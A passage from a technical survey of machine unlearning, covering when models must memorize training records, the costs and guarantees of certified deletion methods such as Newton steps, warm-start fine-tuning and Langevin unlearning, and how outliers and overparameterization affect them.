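Feldman's theory concerns labels, but a deletion request usually concerns a whole record. Even if a model needs to memorize a label, it might not have to keep the name, address or background that came with it. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which a model cannot memorize the label without also keeping such details.

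In one task, each example is a string of d bits. Each kind of example has fixed values at a small random set of positions, and the remaining bits are random. The learner has to name the kind of a new string. It could find the fixed positions by comparing several examples of the same kind, but with a singleton it can't tell the few relevant bits from the many irrelevant ones.

In an example with strings of 10,000 bits, each kind of string has 500 fixed bits. A new string agrees with a stored string of its own kind at about 5,250 positions, because it matches the 500 fixed bits and about half of the rest. It agrees with an unrelated string at about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. The margin is therefore five standard deviations, which is usually enough to pick out the right kind from a thousand. If the model had kept only half of each string, the margin would shrink to about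 3.5 standard deviations. The closest of a thousand unrelated strings is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so mistakes would become common.

Brown and colleagues proved that in tasks like this, every learner close to the best accuracy must encode a constant fraction of all the bits in its training data, most of them irrelevant, whatever the training method or type of model. In another task, which imitates predicting the next symbol of a text, the model has to encode nearly everything about a large subset of the examples. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could extract this information, so they also attacked simple classifiers trained on synthetic data. Using only the classifiers' outputs, they recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the singletons.

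In such a task, the original and retrained models differ by much more than one label. The original encodes most of the deleted record, including irrelevant details that the retrained model doesn't contain. Training the original to give the wrong label would not remove those details. But the theorem assumes that the kinds are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the theorem to hold without this assumption, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't separate the two.

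A learner also has to memorize less about a kind when it has more examples of it. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how much irrelevant information a learner must keep when it has k examples of a kind. For kinds shaped like bell curves in d dimensions, the minimum is about d/k bits in total, ignoring constant factors. With d = 10,000, that is 10,000 bits for a single example but 1,000 bits for ten examples together, or 100 for each. In the fixed-bits task, each additional example divides the minimum by about four. A second or third example of a kind therefore reduces the gap left by deleting one of them, but how quickly the gap shrinks depends on the data.

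### Combinations of memorized features

A single example can also affect predictions on inputs very unlike it. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each example combines a few features from a long-tailed list. Most training examples that contain a rare feature contain only one, and the model has learned the weights of the other, common features from other data. The rest of the answer must come from the rare feature, so the model can learn that feature's weight from one appearance. It can then predict well on combinations of rare features that never occurred together in training. If the training answers contain noise with variance σ², the expected error on a combination of t such features is at most about σ²t, ignoring logarithmic factors.

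They tested the idea on small neural networks that had to add up the numbers shown in three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits. Ten were characters from other alphabets, each assigned a number from 0 to 9 and included only once in the training data. The test examples combined two of these characters. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits memorization, its test loss rose to 2.87, although its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.02. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so the benefit of memorization depends on the architecture.

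If someone deleted the only example of one of these characters, the retrained network could not learn that character's number, and every sum that includes it would be unreliable. Checking the deleted example and others like it would miss most of those sums. The evidence is narrow, though. The test reused the same character images that the networks had trained on, so it did not measure whether a network recognises a new drawing of a character that appeared once in training. Weight decay also affects everything a network learns, not just how well it memorizes rare examples.

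### When other data can predict the label

For deletion, the most important assumption is that the rest of the data does not indicate a singleton's label. Feldman's theory doesn't require this of every singleton, but as other data become more informative about a singleton, its memorization score and the accuracy lost by ignoring it both shrink. If other examples were enough to predict the right label 90% of the time in the Zipf example, ignoring the singletons would lower accuracy by 0.8 points instead of 7. No singleton could then have a score much above 0.1 unless the other data were less informative about it than average.

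Feldman and Zhang's experiment with the CIFAR-100 pairs roughly tests the assumption. After they removed the memorized training images, the networks still classified 45% of the partner test images correctly, compared with the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. So the networks could often classify these test images using the other training data, even though the images were chosen because one training image strongly influenced how they were classified. Completely isolated kinds are an extreme case, and many real examples lie between them and the redundant ones.

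Feldman and Zhang also trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except its last layer, and trained thousands of new last layers on random 70% subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. This doesn't show that a good enough representation removes the need to memorize, because the representation had already learned from the labels of all the images, including those left out of each subset. They conclude that most of the memorization takes place in the earlier layers, which place a memorized image close to others of its class. An owner who responded to a deletion request by retraining only the last layer would therefore leave most of the memorized information in place.

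The pretrained model in Zheng and Jiang's experiments is a fairer test because it had learned from general text but not from the labels of the three tasks. Removing memorized examples still did more damage than removing random ones, so general pretraining didn't make the unusual examples redundant. However, the tasks were small, with at most 10,000 training examples each, and a model with broader pretraining might need fewer unusual examples.

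The theory also assumes that memorizing one example changes the predictions for others of its kind. Otherwise, fitting the training data would not affect accuracy on new examples, since one could reverse a model's answers only on the training images. Feldman multiplies the estimated loss of accuracy from each misclassified singleton by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how closely predictions within a kind change together. The factor can be 1 for a nearest-neighbour classifier with well-separated kinds, and Feldman proved that it is close to 1 for certain linear classifiers when examples of different kinds are nearly unrelated. There is no such proof for deep networks. The image pairs are evidence that the link exists for some kinds, but a network can also memorize an odd image without improving on similar ones. Deleting that image would leave the rest of the model's behaviour almost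 unchanged, yet the starting gap on the image itself would be as large as for a useful singleton.

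## When does a cheap update provably match retraining?

An owner who can't leave the model unchanged after a deletion request may still be able to avoid full retraining. In most methods that have a proof and need less compute than retraining, the owner starts from the trained weights ŵ and moves them towards ŵ′, the weights that minimise the average loss on the retain set. A theorem gives an upper limit Δ on the remaining distance. The owner then adds enough random noise to every weight to hide a difference of that size.

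As calculated earlier, noise with a standard deviation of 10Δ gives an ε of about 0.49 at δ = 0.00001. In a model with d weights, this noise moves the weight vector by about 10Δ√d, so the resulting model's accuracy depends on how small the update can make Δ.

Even a tiny Δ needs noise to hide it. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model in which each training example has a feature of its own. Retraining without an example gives its feature a weight of exactly zero. If an update leaves a weight of 0.001, anyone who inspects the model can tell that the example was once in the data.

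### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues move the weights with a single step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss around ŵ by a quadratic function and jumps to the minimum of that function. For a forget set of m examples, the new weights are

w̄ = ŵ + (1/(n − m)) · H⁻¹ · Σ_{z ∈ U} ∇f(ŵ, z).

The sum is the combined pull of the deleted examples. H is the Hessian of the retain-set loss at ŵ, a d × d matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. Its inverse converts the pull into a distance. In the earlier example of deleting the 4 from a mean of four numbers, H is 1 and the step gives exactly the retrained mean. For every least-squares regression, the loss is quadratic, so the step is exact and no noise is needed.

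For other losses, the curvature changes between ŵ and ŵ′. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, the step leaves a distance of at most M/(2μ) times the square of the starting distance. Combining this with the earlier bound on the starting distance gives

Δ ≤ M·L²·m² / (2μ³(n − m)²).

Sekhari and colleagues add noise to hide this distance. The table below uses L = M = 1, μ = 0.1, a million examples and 10,000 weights. The last two columns show how far the noise moves the weight vector.

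| Examples removed | Starting distance | Distance after the step | Noise if the owner does nothing | Noise after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000005 | 0.01 | 0.0000005 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 101 | 51 |

The step helps a lot with small requests, because squaring a small distance makes it far smaller. For 10,000 deletions, it only halves the noise, leaving it more than twice the width of the region that can contain the weights. With μ = 0.01, the bound for 10,000 deletions would be 51 units after the step, compared with 1 unit without it.

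Guo and colleagues add their noise during training instead, as a random linear term in the loss. The random pull from this term hides any pull that the step fails to remove. For logistic regression on examples of length at most 1, they bound the remaining pull by 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a million examples, the bound is 0.01 at λ = 0.01. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.0001, it is 100, which is useless because doing nothing would leave a pull of at most 2. They also derive a bound from the actual data, which is much tighter in practice.

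The errors left by each update can add up across deletion requests. The noise chosen at training time can therefore mask only a limited number of deletions before the owner has to retrain.

The Hessian also requires a lot of computation and memory. Computing it takes about nd² operations, which the owner can do before any request arrives. Inverting it takes about d³ more for each request. For a model with 10,000 weights, the Hessian has 100 million entries, and inverting it takes about 10¹² operations. For a network with a billion weights, storing the Hessian at four bytes per entry would take four million terabytes.

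### The warm start

The owner can instead continue ordinary gradient descent from ŵ, using only the retain set, and add noise at the end. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, analyse this "warm start". If the curvature of the loss lies between μ and β everywhere, each step of size 1/β multiplies the distance to ŵ′ by at most 1 − μ/β. The number of steps needed to reach a distance Δ is therefore about

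ln(starting distance / Δ) / ln(1/(1 − μ/β)).

Suppose μ = 0.1 and β = 1, and the owner of the model with 10,000 weights wants the noise to move the weight vector by only 0.01. Then Δ must be 0.00001. Removing 100 examples takes 44 steps and removing 10,000 takes 88, while training from a point 10 units away takes about 131. The warm start therefore works for the 10,000-example removal, which was too large for the Newton step, but it takes only a third fewer steps than retraining.

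Each step passes over the whole retain set and takes about nd operations. In this example, the 88 steps take about as much computation as inverting the Hessian. The warm start needs little memory beyond the d weights, but the owner must keep the retain set. The owner can compute the Newton step from just a stored Hessian and the deleted examples, by subtracting those examples' share of the curvature.

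A larger model spreads the noise over more weights, so Δ has to be smaller. The number of extra steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of d. Multiplying the number of weights by 10,000 requires a Δ a hundred times smaller, which takes 44 more steps.

The distance from the warm start to the retrained weights depends on the deleted examples. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, bound this distance by m/(nμ) times the length of the deleted examples' average gradient at the *retrained* weights. For the mean, the retrained value of 5/3 differs from the deleted value of 4 by 7/3, and a quarter of that is 0.58, the actual distance between the original and retrained means. Deletion therefore takes little compute when the retrained model would predict the deleted examples well. It would predict most singletons badly, and a single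 extreme outlier can make the warm start slower than retraining.

### How many examples can an owner delete?

Sekhari and colleagues compare methods by their *deletion capacity*, the largest number of examples that an owner can delete while the expected loss on new data stays within a fixed amount b of the best possible loss. The bound must hold even for the most damaging choice of deletions.

With ε = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the capacities for strongly convex losses are as follows.

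- Private training, followed by doing nothing: n√(b/d). Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for this approach.
- The Newton step: n times the smaller of b and √b/d^(1/4), by Sekhari and colleagues' original analysis. Regehr and colleagues improved this to n times the smaller of √b and (b/d)^(1/4).
- The warm start: n√b.

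These formulas allow a small δ, so the error from private training grows with d instead of the d² given earlier for δ = 0. For a million examples and b = 0.01, the formulas give the following numbers.

| Weights | Private training | Newton step, original analysis | Newton step, improved analysis | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
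| 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 100,000 |

Private training needs enough noise to hide the whole starting gap, and the Newton step needs enough to hide the gap that remains after one step. In both cases, the total noise grows with the number of weights. The warm start avoids this by taking more steps until the remaining gap is small enough.

The original proof of the warm start's capacity contained an error, which Regehr and colleagues found. It treated the gradient of the expected loss on new data as zero at ŵ′. But ŵ′ minimises the loss on the retained examples, so the gradient on new data is usually not zero there. Their corrected proof compares the output with the exact retrained model and gives an error of order 1/n + (m/n)², plus terms for the noise and for stopping the descent early. This is the same order as for retraining, so the capacity of n√b survives. (Allouah and colleagues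 have since corrected their own analysis too.)

Retraining has the same capacity as the warm start, so capacity alone can't show whether a shortcut is worthwhile. Allouah and colleagues therefore also count how many examples a method can remove in a given amount of computing time. The Newton step can't remove any until there is enough time to compute and invert the Hessian, while the warm start's capacity grows exponentially with the time available.

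### The best possible accuracy

Regehr and colleagues also asked how accurate an unlearned model could be if time and storage didn't matter. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the smallest achievable error above that of the best model is of order

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

The upper and lower bounds agree up to a factor of β/μ. The 1/n term is the usual error from learning on a finite sample, and the other term is the error from unlearning. Retraining has the same error without the exponential factor.

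With a million examples and 10,000 deletions, 1/n is one millionth and (m/n)² is 100 millionths. The second number is so large because the formula allows for the worst choice of deletions. Retraining after 10,000 random deletions would have an error of only about 1.01 millionths. For a model with 100 weights, the formula gives:

| ε | Cost of unlearning, in millionths | Total error, in millionths |
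|---|---|---|
| 0 (retraining) | 100 | 101 |
| 1 | 98 | 99 |
| 10 | 82 | 83 |
| 100 | 14 | 15 |
| 235 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 1 |

No method can have much better worst-case accuracy than retraining until ε is about as large as d, the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, ε would have to be around a billion. The guarantee is meaningless well before that, since even at ε = 100 an event may be 10⁴³ times as likely under one model as under the other. At any ε that offers real protection, a shortcut can save time but can't noticeably improve on retraining's worst-case accuracy.

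The proof uses datasets that become identical after deletion. Suppose that about 2,000 of a million examples equal some vector v, the rest are zero, and the owner must delete all 2,000 together with 8,000 of the zeros. The retain set then contains only zeros, so the reference distribution is the same for every v. But the original average is 0.002v, so an accurate estimate of it must be near a different point for each v. If the unlearned model still gave an accurate estimate, the guarantee would require the reference distribution to put a probability of roughly e^(−ε) near each of those points. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there can be at most about e^ε such points. The number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with d, so ε must be of order d for the unlearned model to still estimate the original average accurately.

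For larger ε, Regehr and colleagues give a method that achieves the optimal rate, but it does so by returning a model close to the original. After a real deletion request, it nearly always picks a random point in a small ball around ŵ, the minimum for the full data. When it runs on the retain set with nothing to delete, it nearly always picks a point close to ŵ′. In both cases, it occasionally picks a point from a much wider ball around ŵ′, which covers everywhere ŵ could have been. It does this just often enough to keep every probability ratio within e^ε.

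For a model with a single weight, the method can almost ignore a deletion request even when ε isn't very large. Let r be the largest shift that the permitted deletions could cause. At ε = 10, the method satisfies the definition with δ = 0, but it picks from the small ball with a probability of 99.93%, and its result is then within 0.07r of the full-data estimate. At ε = 1, the small ball has a radius of r and the method picks from it less than half the time, so the result reveals much less about the full-data estimate. Meeting the formal definition therefore amounts to forgetting only if ε is small.

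Earlier work measured accuracy only after an actual deletion. Under that weaker requirement, the best method can check whether the dataset is smaller than expected and return a deliberately noisy model if the deleted examples were never there. Regehr and colleagues consider this contrary to the spirit of unlearning, so they require accuracy both after a deletion and when the examples were never there.

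### Matching the noise to the retain set

Noise for differential privacy must be large enough for the worst possible dataset. Unlearning can use less, because the unlearned model and its reference have the same retain set. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) defines *retain sensitivity* as the most a method's output, before noise, could change when up to m examples are added to the actual retain set. Noise scaled to this number is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning. The unlearning run and the reference run both set the noise level from the retain set, so they add the same amount of noise, and the amount reveals nothing about the deleted examples.

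If a million numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding 100 more shifts the median by at most 50 places, or about 0.00005. Noise calibrated to the worst case would have to cover a shift of 1, because two deletions moved the median that far in the earlier dataset of zeros and ones.

For models that minimise a loss, the curvature of the retain-set loss replaces the worst-case μ. The Newton bound improves most because it contains μ³. If the penalty guarantees a curvature of 0.001 but the actual curvature is 0.1, the noise needed without an update falls by a factor of 100, and the noise needed after a Newton step falls by a factor of a million. Heinzler and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits compressed to between 15 and 50 features. With a weak penalty, worst-case noise left the classifiers close to random guessing, while noise matched to the retain set brought them close to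 the accuracy of retraining. Tuning for accuracy often selects weak penalties, so the difference matters in practice.

The saving depends on the data providing curvature in every direction. A linear model with more weights than examples has directions in which the data provide none, and the bound then relies on the penalty. Heinzler and colleagues also leave open how to calculate the sensitivity without as much computation as retraining. Since the amount of noise depends on the retained records, it may reveal something about the people in them.

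### When there are as many weights as examples

Even linear models can violate the usual assumptions if they are large. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026) shows this for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. When the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples, n, keeping the curvature of each example's loss below a fixed limit forces its lower bound μ to shrink like 1/n. The earlier bound on the starting distance, mL/(μ(n − m)), then stops falling as the dataset grows.

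Two papers prove guarantees for this setting without the usual assumptions. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), the noise after t Newton steps must be of order (m³/n)^(2^(t−2)). For m = 10 deletions from n = 1,000,000 examples, this is about 0.03 after one step and 0.001 after two. In the paper's experiments, the noise required after one step damaged parts of the model that should have stayed intact, while the noise required after two steps was much smaller.

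Pandey and colleagues proved that one step is enough if the certificate directly limits how well an observer could distinguish two Gaussian distributions. They attribute the earlier need for a second step to a definition of ε that is poorly suited to Gaussian noise.

Both results cover only small deletion requests. With a million training examples, m³/n reaches 1 at m = 100 deletions, after which extra Newton steps no longer reduce the noise. Pandey and colleagues' proof requires m to be well below n^(1/4), which is about 32 for the same number of examples.

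### Certificates that ignore how the model was trained

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a bound on the distance to a single minimum is usually unavailable. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) examines noisy fine-tuning, which doesn't need such a bound. The owner first shrinks the weight vector, if necessary, to fit inside a ball of fixed radius, then trains on the retain set with shortened gradients and added noise, as in private training. After enough steps, the noise makes it hard to tell which point in the ball training started from. This holds even when the two possible starting points are the original and retrained models, so the result meets the definition of unlearning for any network or loss.

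On a small image classifier, however, accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% as soon as unlearning began, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning didn't restore it. The noise affects every weight, so its length grows with √d, where d is the number of weights, while the shortened gradients stay the same length.

Dolgova and Stich argue that no certificate of this kind can reliably give a good model much faster than retraining. Because it covers every starting point in the ball, it also covers random weights that have never been trained. It therefore implies

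Pr[poor model from random weights] ≤ e^ε · Pr[poor model from trained weights] + 2δ.

Suppose that ε = 1 and that a short run from the trained weights produces a poor model 1% of the time. The same short run from random weights would then produce a poor model with probability at most 2.7% + 2δ. That would make it a faster way to train from scratch, which is impossible if retraining was already as fast as possible.

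This argument works only when ε is small. At ε = 10, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 220 on a probability, so there is no contradiction. The argument also requires the number of steps to be independent of the starting point, and it assumes that retraining to a slightly lower standard would take about as long.

To avoid the problem, Dolgova and Stich replace the radius of the ball with a high-probability limit on the distance between the original and retrained models. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time. This prevented most of the accuracy collapse in their experiments, but the certificate now holds only if the owner has estimated the distance correctly. An estimate based on deleting ordinary examples could be too low for unusual ones.

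### Langevin unlearning

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, take account of the training method from the start. They train with noisy gradient descent,

w_{t+1} = Π(w_t − η∇F(w_t) + √(2ησ²) · ξ_t),

where F is the average loss, η is the step size, ξ_t is fresh Gaussian noise and Π returns the weights to a fixed ball if they leave it. The individual weights never settle, but their probability distribution does. Even when the loss is non-convex, it converges to a single distribution that depends on the data and not on the starting point, because the noise eventually carries the weights across every ridge.

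To delete an example, the owner replaces it with another one and continues the same process. The distribution then drifts from the one for the old data to the one for the new data. If their Rényi divergence of order α is at most ε₀ at the start, then after K steps it is at most

ε₀ · exp(−(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K)/α),

where each c_k is positive. Retraining would move towards the same distribution, but usually from much further away. The value of ε₀ falls like 1/n², so the advantage over retraining grows with the size of the dataset.

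The proof requires a smooth loss, gradients of bounded size (which the owner can enforce by clipping them), and a gradient computed over the entire dataset at every step. It also assumes that training has run until the distribution settles, although Chien and colleagues show how to allow for stopping slightly short of that point.

How fast the gap closes depends on the shape of the loss. For a strongly convex loss with μ = 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and α = 2, the divergence falls by a factor of e about every 1,000 steps. For a non-convex loss, the guaranteed progress per step shrinks exponentially with the square of the ball's radius. With a radius of 1, the same step size, σ = 1, and a smoothness constant and gradient limit of 1, the theorem guarantees the same reduction only after about 10⁹² steps, though actual progress may be far faster.

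Chien and colleagues therefore tested the method only on logistic regression. After deleting one example, one step met the guarantee and gave accuracy similar to retraining for 10,000 steps. Deleting 100 examples took up to about 2,500 steps. The comparison somewhat favors unlearning, because retraining began from weights drawn around 1,000, far from any good solution.

### What large networks break

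In a large network, the loss has no unique minimum. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions, so two equally good models can have weights that are far apart. The loss is also flat in some directions and curves downwards in others, so μ is zero or negative. A penalty strong enough to correct this everywhere would outweigh the data. Without a positive μ, neither the Newton bound nor the guarantee on the warm start's progress holds.

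The warm start does not need convexity if the loss has a unique minimum and the owner has a method that reliably finds it. Allouah and colleagues give principal component analysis and matrix completion as examples. Large networks meet neither condition, and their trainers normally stop well before any minimum. Trainers also use small random batches, which the form of Langevin unlearning described above does not cover.

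One practical compromise is to freeze the network and certify only a final linear layer. Chien and colleagues did this for their colour-image test, using features from a publicly available network. The theory applies because training the last layer alone is a convex problem with relatively few weights. But the guarantee covers the whole model only if the frozen layers, where Feldman and Zhang located most memorization, were never trained on the forget set.

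## What changes when the removed data is unlike the rest?

The guarantees for the Newton step and the warm start assume a limit L on how strongly any one example can pull on the weights. Most records stay well within this limit, but corrupted records that owners need to delete may exceed it, and an attacker can plant an extreme record and then request its removal. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work in which planted records slowed certified unlearning so much that the owner had to retrain. They therefore add a harder setting to the theory, in which the retain set still comes from the same source as future data but the forget set can contain anything.

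### One outlier can make the warm start slower than retraining

The proof that a single example can do this much damage uses the mean. If the example to be deleted lies at a distance of n·r from the mean of the n − 1 retained examples, including it moves the mean by exactly r. Since the example can lie anywhere, r can be as large as an attacker likes. For instance, if 999 numbers average 0 and the thousandth is a million, the mean of all 1,000 numbers is 1,000.

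The loss here, ½(w − z)², has curvature 1 everywhere, so strong convexity alone doesn't prevent the problem. The earlier bound on the starting distance, mL/(μ(n − m)), still holds, but L has to be at least as large as the outlier's gradient. For least-squares regression with unrestricted weights, no finite L works.

The warm start begins at the displaced model, so it can begin further from the retrained minimum than an arbitrary starting point would. With the earlier values of μ = 0.1 and β = 1, training from 10 units away took about 131 steps to come within 0.00001 of that minimum. If an outlier has moved the model by 1,000 units, the warm start takes about 175 steps. It still reaches the right model, so the outlier slows training without making the result less accurate.

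The slowdown has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the solution, so moving the outlier ten times further away adds only about 22 steps. With a million examples, the outlier would have to lie 10 million units from the others to cancel the advantage of starting from the trained model rather than from a point 10 units from the solution. Without strong convexity, the attack is more serious because the number of steps can grow with the square of the starting distance.

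Allouah and colleagues address this problem by changing the original training so that no small group of examples can move the model far. At each step, the trainer computes every example's gradient separately, discards the m largest and m smallest gradient values for each weight, and averages the rest. When a deletion request arrives, the owner runs ordinary gradient descent on the retain set, starting from this model, and adds noise as before.

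For the mean, this procedure converges to a trimmed mean. Suppose the data are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, and the 1,000 will later be deleted. The ordinary mean is 201.8, and the correct answer after deletion is 2.25. With m = 1, training ignores the 0 and the 1,000 and gives 3. The distance that unlearning has to cover falls from 199.55 to 0.75, and it would still be 0.75 if the outlier were a billion.

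In general, after enough robust training,

loss on the retain set above its minimum ≤ (45m/(μn)) · E,

where E is the average squared length of the retained examples' gradients at the retrained minimum. E measures how badly the best model fits the retained data, and nothing in the formula depends on what the deleted examples contain. With a million examples, one deletion, μ = 0.1 and E = 1, the model starts at most 0.095 from the retrained minimum. Reaching the same accuracy as before then takes at most 87 steps, wherever the outlier lies.

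Even when nobody attacks, robust training gives a much weaker guarantee for deletions that were already easy. Its bound on the starting distance grows with √(m/n), while the ordinary bound grows roughly with m/n and was 0.00001 for one typical deletion with L = 1. The owner must also decide in advance how many examples to trim.

The theorem's stated limit on the size of the forget set also appears too high. With μ = 0.1 and β = 1, that limit is about 27% of the data, but the proof needs an inequality that holds at those values only when the forget set is below about 0.4% of the data. The argument works for a few outliers, but the evidence for larger groups comes from the experiments.

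Those experiments used linear regression on 1,000 synthetic examples, with forget sets of 1, 100 and 450. Allouah and colleagues created the outliers by shifting the labels of ordinary inputs by a fixed amount. Unlearning took up to ten times as many steps after ordinary training as after robust training, with the same amount of computation per step. The experiments are a good test of the mechanism in a problem that fits the theory, but they provide little evidence about deep networks.

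The 2026 correction to the paper hardly affects any of this. Regehr and colleagues found an error in a general result that converts loss on the retained examples into loss on new data. Neither the one-outlier proof nor the bound on the starting distance uses that result. The guarantee for accuracy on new data does, but the correction changed only its numerical constants.

### Estimating one example's influence from its gradients

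Unlike extreme outliers, most examples have far less influence than a worst-case theorem allows for. Langevin unlearning continues noisy gradient descent on the retain set, and its original analysis starts from the same worst-case divergence for every example. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with a separate value for each example, the *per-instance privacy loss*.

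To see where the figure comes from, compare two noisy training runs that have reached the same weights, one with the example in its data and one without. If the next batch leaves the example out, both runs make the same kind of update. If the batch includes it, the example's gradient shifts the update by its length g, and the noise, with standard deviation σ, partly hides the shift. When each batch includes the example with probability q, the Rényi divergence of order 2 that one step adds is

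ln(1 + q²(e^(g²/σ²) − 1)).

Adding this up over all the steps limits how far apart the original and retrained models can be. The full theorem also averages over the weights the run might have reached and uses somewhat higher orders, but the gradient length enters the same way.

Suppose training uses batches of 100 from 50,000 images and makes 150 passes, or 75,000 steps. The table assumes the gradient keeps the same length throughout.

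| Gradient length, in units of σ | Privacy loss after 75,000 steps | Steps needed to reduce it to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 16 | 5,100 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 10,100 |

The last column uses the rate from the earlier strongly convex example, where 1,000 steps of noisy fine-tuning reduced the divergence by a factor of e. Because each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining divergence, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss. The loss in the last row is almost 5,000 times the loss in the second, but removing it takes only about six times as many steps. An example with consistently small gradients needs no update.

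This method can get only so close to retraining. Retraining stops after a set number of steps, while the unlearned model trains for those steps and then continues. Unless training had already settled, that difference remains in the bound however long the fine-tuning lasts. Sepahvand and colleagues also use a one-way definition, which requires only that no event be much more likely after unlearning than after retraining. The definitions used so far also require the reverse.

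The privacy loss covers all of training, so it can be high for a memorized example whose gradient is tiny by the end. Even so, Sepahvand and colleagues found that the final gradient alone correlated well with the privacy loss, although the average gradient over all of training was the best of the simple substitutes. The privacy loss also correlated strongly with a proxy for the memorization score that takes little compute and is based on the model's confidence in the correct label throughout training.

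Sepahvand and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, a set of house-number images. They estimated every image's privacy loss from 35 checkpoints of one training run, ranked the images by it, and picked five forget sets of 1,000 images each at evenly spaced positions in the ranking. They then fine-tuned the original model on the retain set and counted the passes needed to come within 5% of models retrained without the forget set. They averaged the results over ten runs of each configuration.

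They measured closeness to the retrained models by accuracy on the forget set, by how well a simple classifier guessed which images the model had trained on, and by whether the model still responded to noise patterns they had planted in the forget set. On all three measures, forget sets with a higher average privacy loss took longer to remove. The order was the same with noisy training and with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

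The theory requires added noise, so it doesn't cover ordinary training. For that case, Sepahvand and colleagues calculated privacy losses as if training had included a small amount of noise, and the amount they assumed barely affected the ranking. They also compared their ranking with other measures of difficulty, including average gradient length and the stand-in for memorization. Forget sets of 600, 1,000 and 2,000 examples took longer to remove when chosen for highest privacy loss than when chosen by any of the other measures.

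They also measured the loss along a straight line between two networks' weights, after matching up the hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. The loss usually rises along the way, and the height of this barrier roughly measures how differently the two networks solved the task. Before unlearning, the barrier between the original and retrained models was higher for forget sets with a higher privacy loss. After fine-tuning, the barrier between the fine-tuned and retrained models was about as high as the one between two independently retrained models.

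These results are encouraging for fine-tuning, but they show only which deletions are harder to approximate and don't guarantee that any particular deletion matches retraining. A model can come within 5% of a retrained one on average over 1,000 images and still differ substantially on a few of them. The theorem also covers deleting only one example, whereas every test deleted hundreds or thousands.

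Sepahvand and colleagues admit that the available bounds for groups are too loose to fill this gap. One approach must raise the Rényi order α for every additional deleted example, which quickly makes the bound useless. They also tried comparing the gradients of the full data with those of the retain set, but this gave similar values for forget sets that in practice needed different amounts of fine-tuning. They therefore rank forget sets by the average of the individual losses, although no proof supports this method. Like the memorization score, the average could miss near-duplicates, because each copy keeps the other's gradients small.

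### A label stored where the retained data never reaches

The logarithm in both results depends on every step narrowing the gap by some fraction. In a model with enough weights to fit all its training data, further training on the retain set may not narrow the gap at all.

Suppose a linear model has three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, one for each feature. Of 1,000 training examples, 999 have only the first feature, with a value of 1, and the label 2. The last example has only the second feature, also with a value of 1, and the label 5. No example has the third feature, so any weights of the form (2, 5, c) fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero never changes the third weight, so it gives (2, 5, 0), the smallest of these solutions.

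The owner now has to delete the last example. Retraining from zero gives (2, 0, 0), since no retained example has the second feature. The original model still has the deleted label, 5, as its second weight. An example's gradient is its prediction error times its features, so the gradient's second component is zero for every retained example, whatever the weights are. Fine-tuning on the retain set therefore never changes the 5, whichever batches are randomly drawn.

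The retain-set loss has no curvature along the second weight, so μ = 0. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − μ/β = 1, leaving it unchanged.

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves a more general version that doesn't need a private feature. If a model fits every example exactly and an exact fit minimises the loss, the gradient of every example's loss is zero. Gradient descent on the retain set, gradient ascent on the forget set, or a combination of the two then leaves the weights unchanged. So does the Newton step, which multiplies the deleted examples' gradients by a matrix, because those gradients are zero. If the update also includes noise, the result is the original model plus noise.

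The usual loss for classifiers doesn't quite meet this condition, because it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident and never reaches its minimum. In a well-trained classifier the gradients are tiny but not zero, so fine-tuning can still make some progress.

### What weight decay and noise can do

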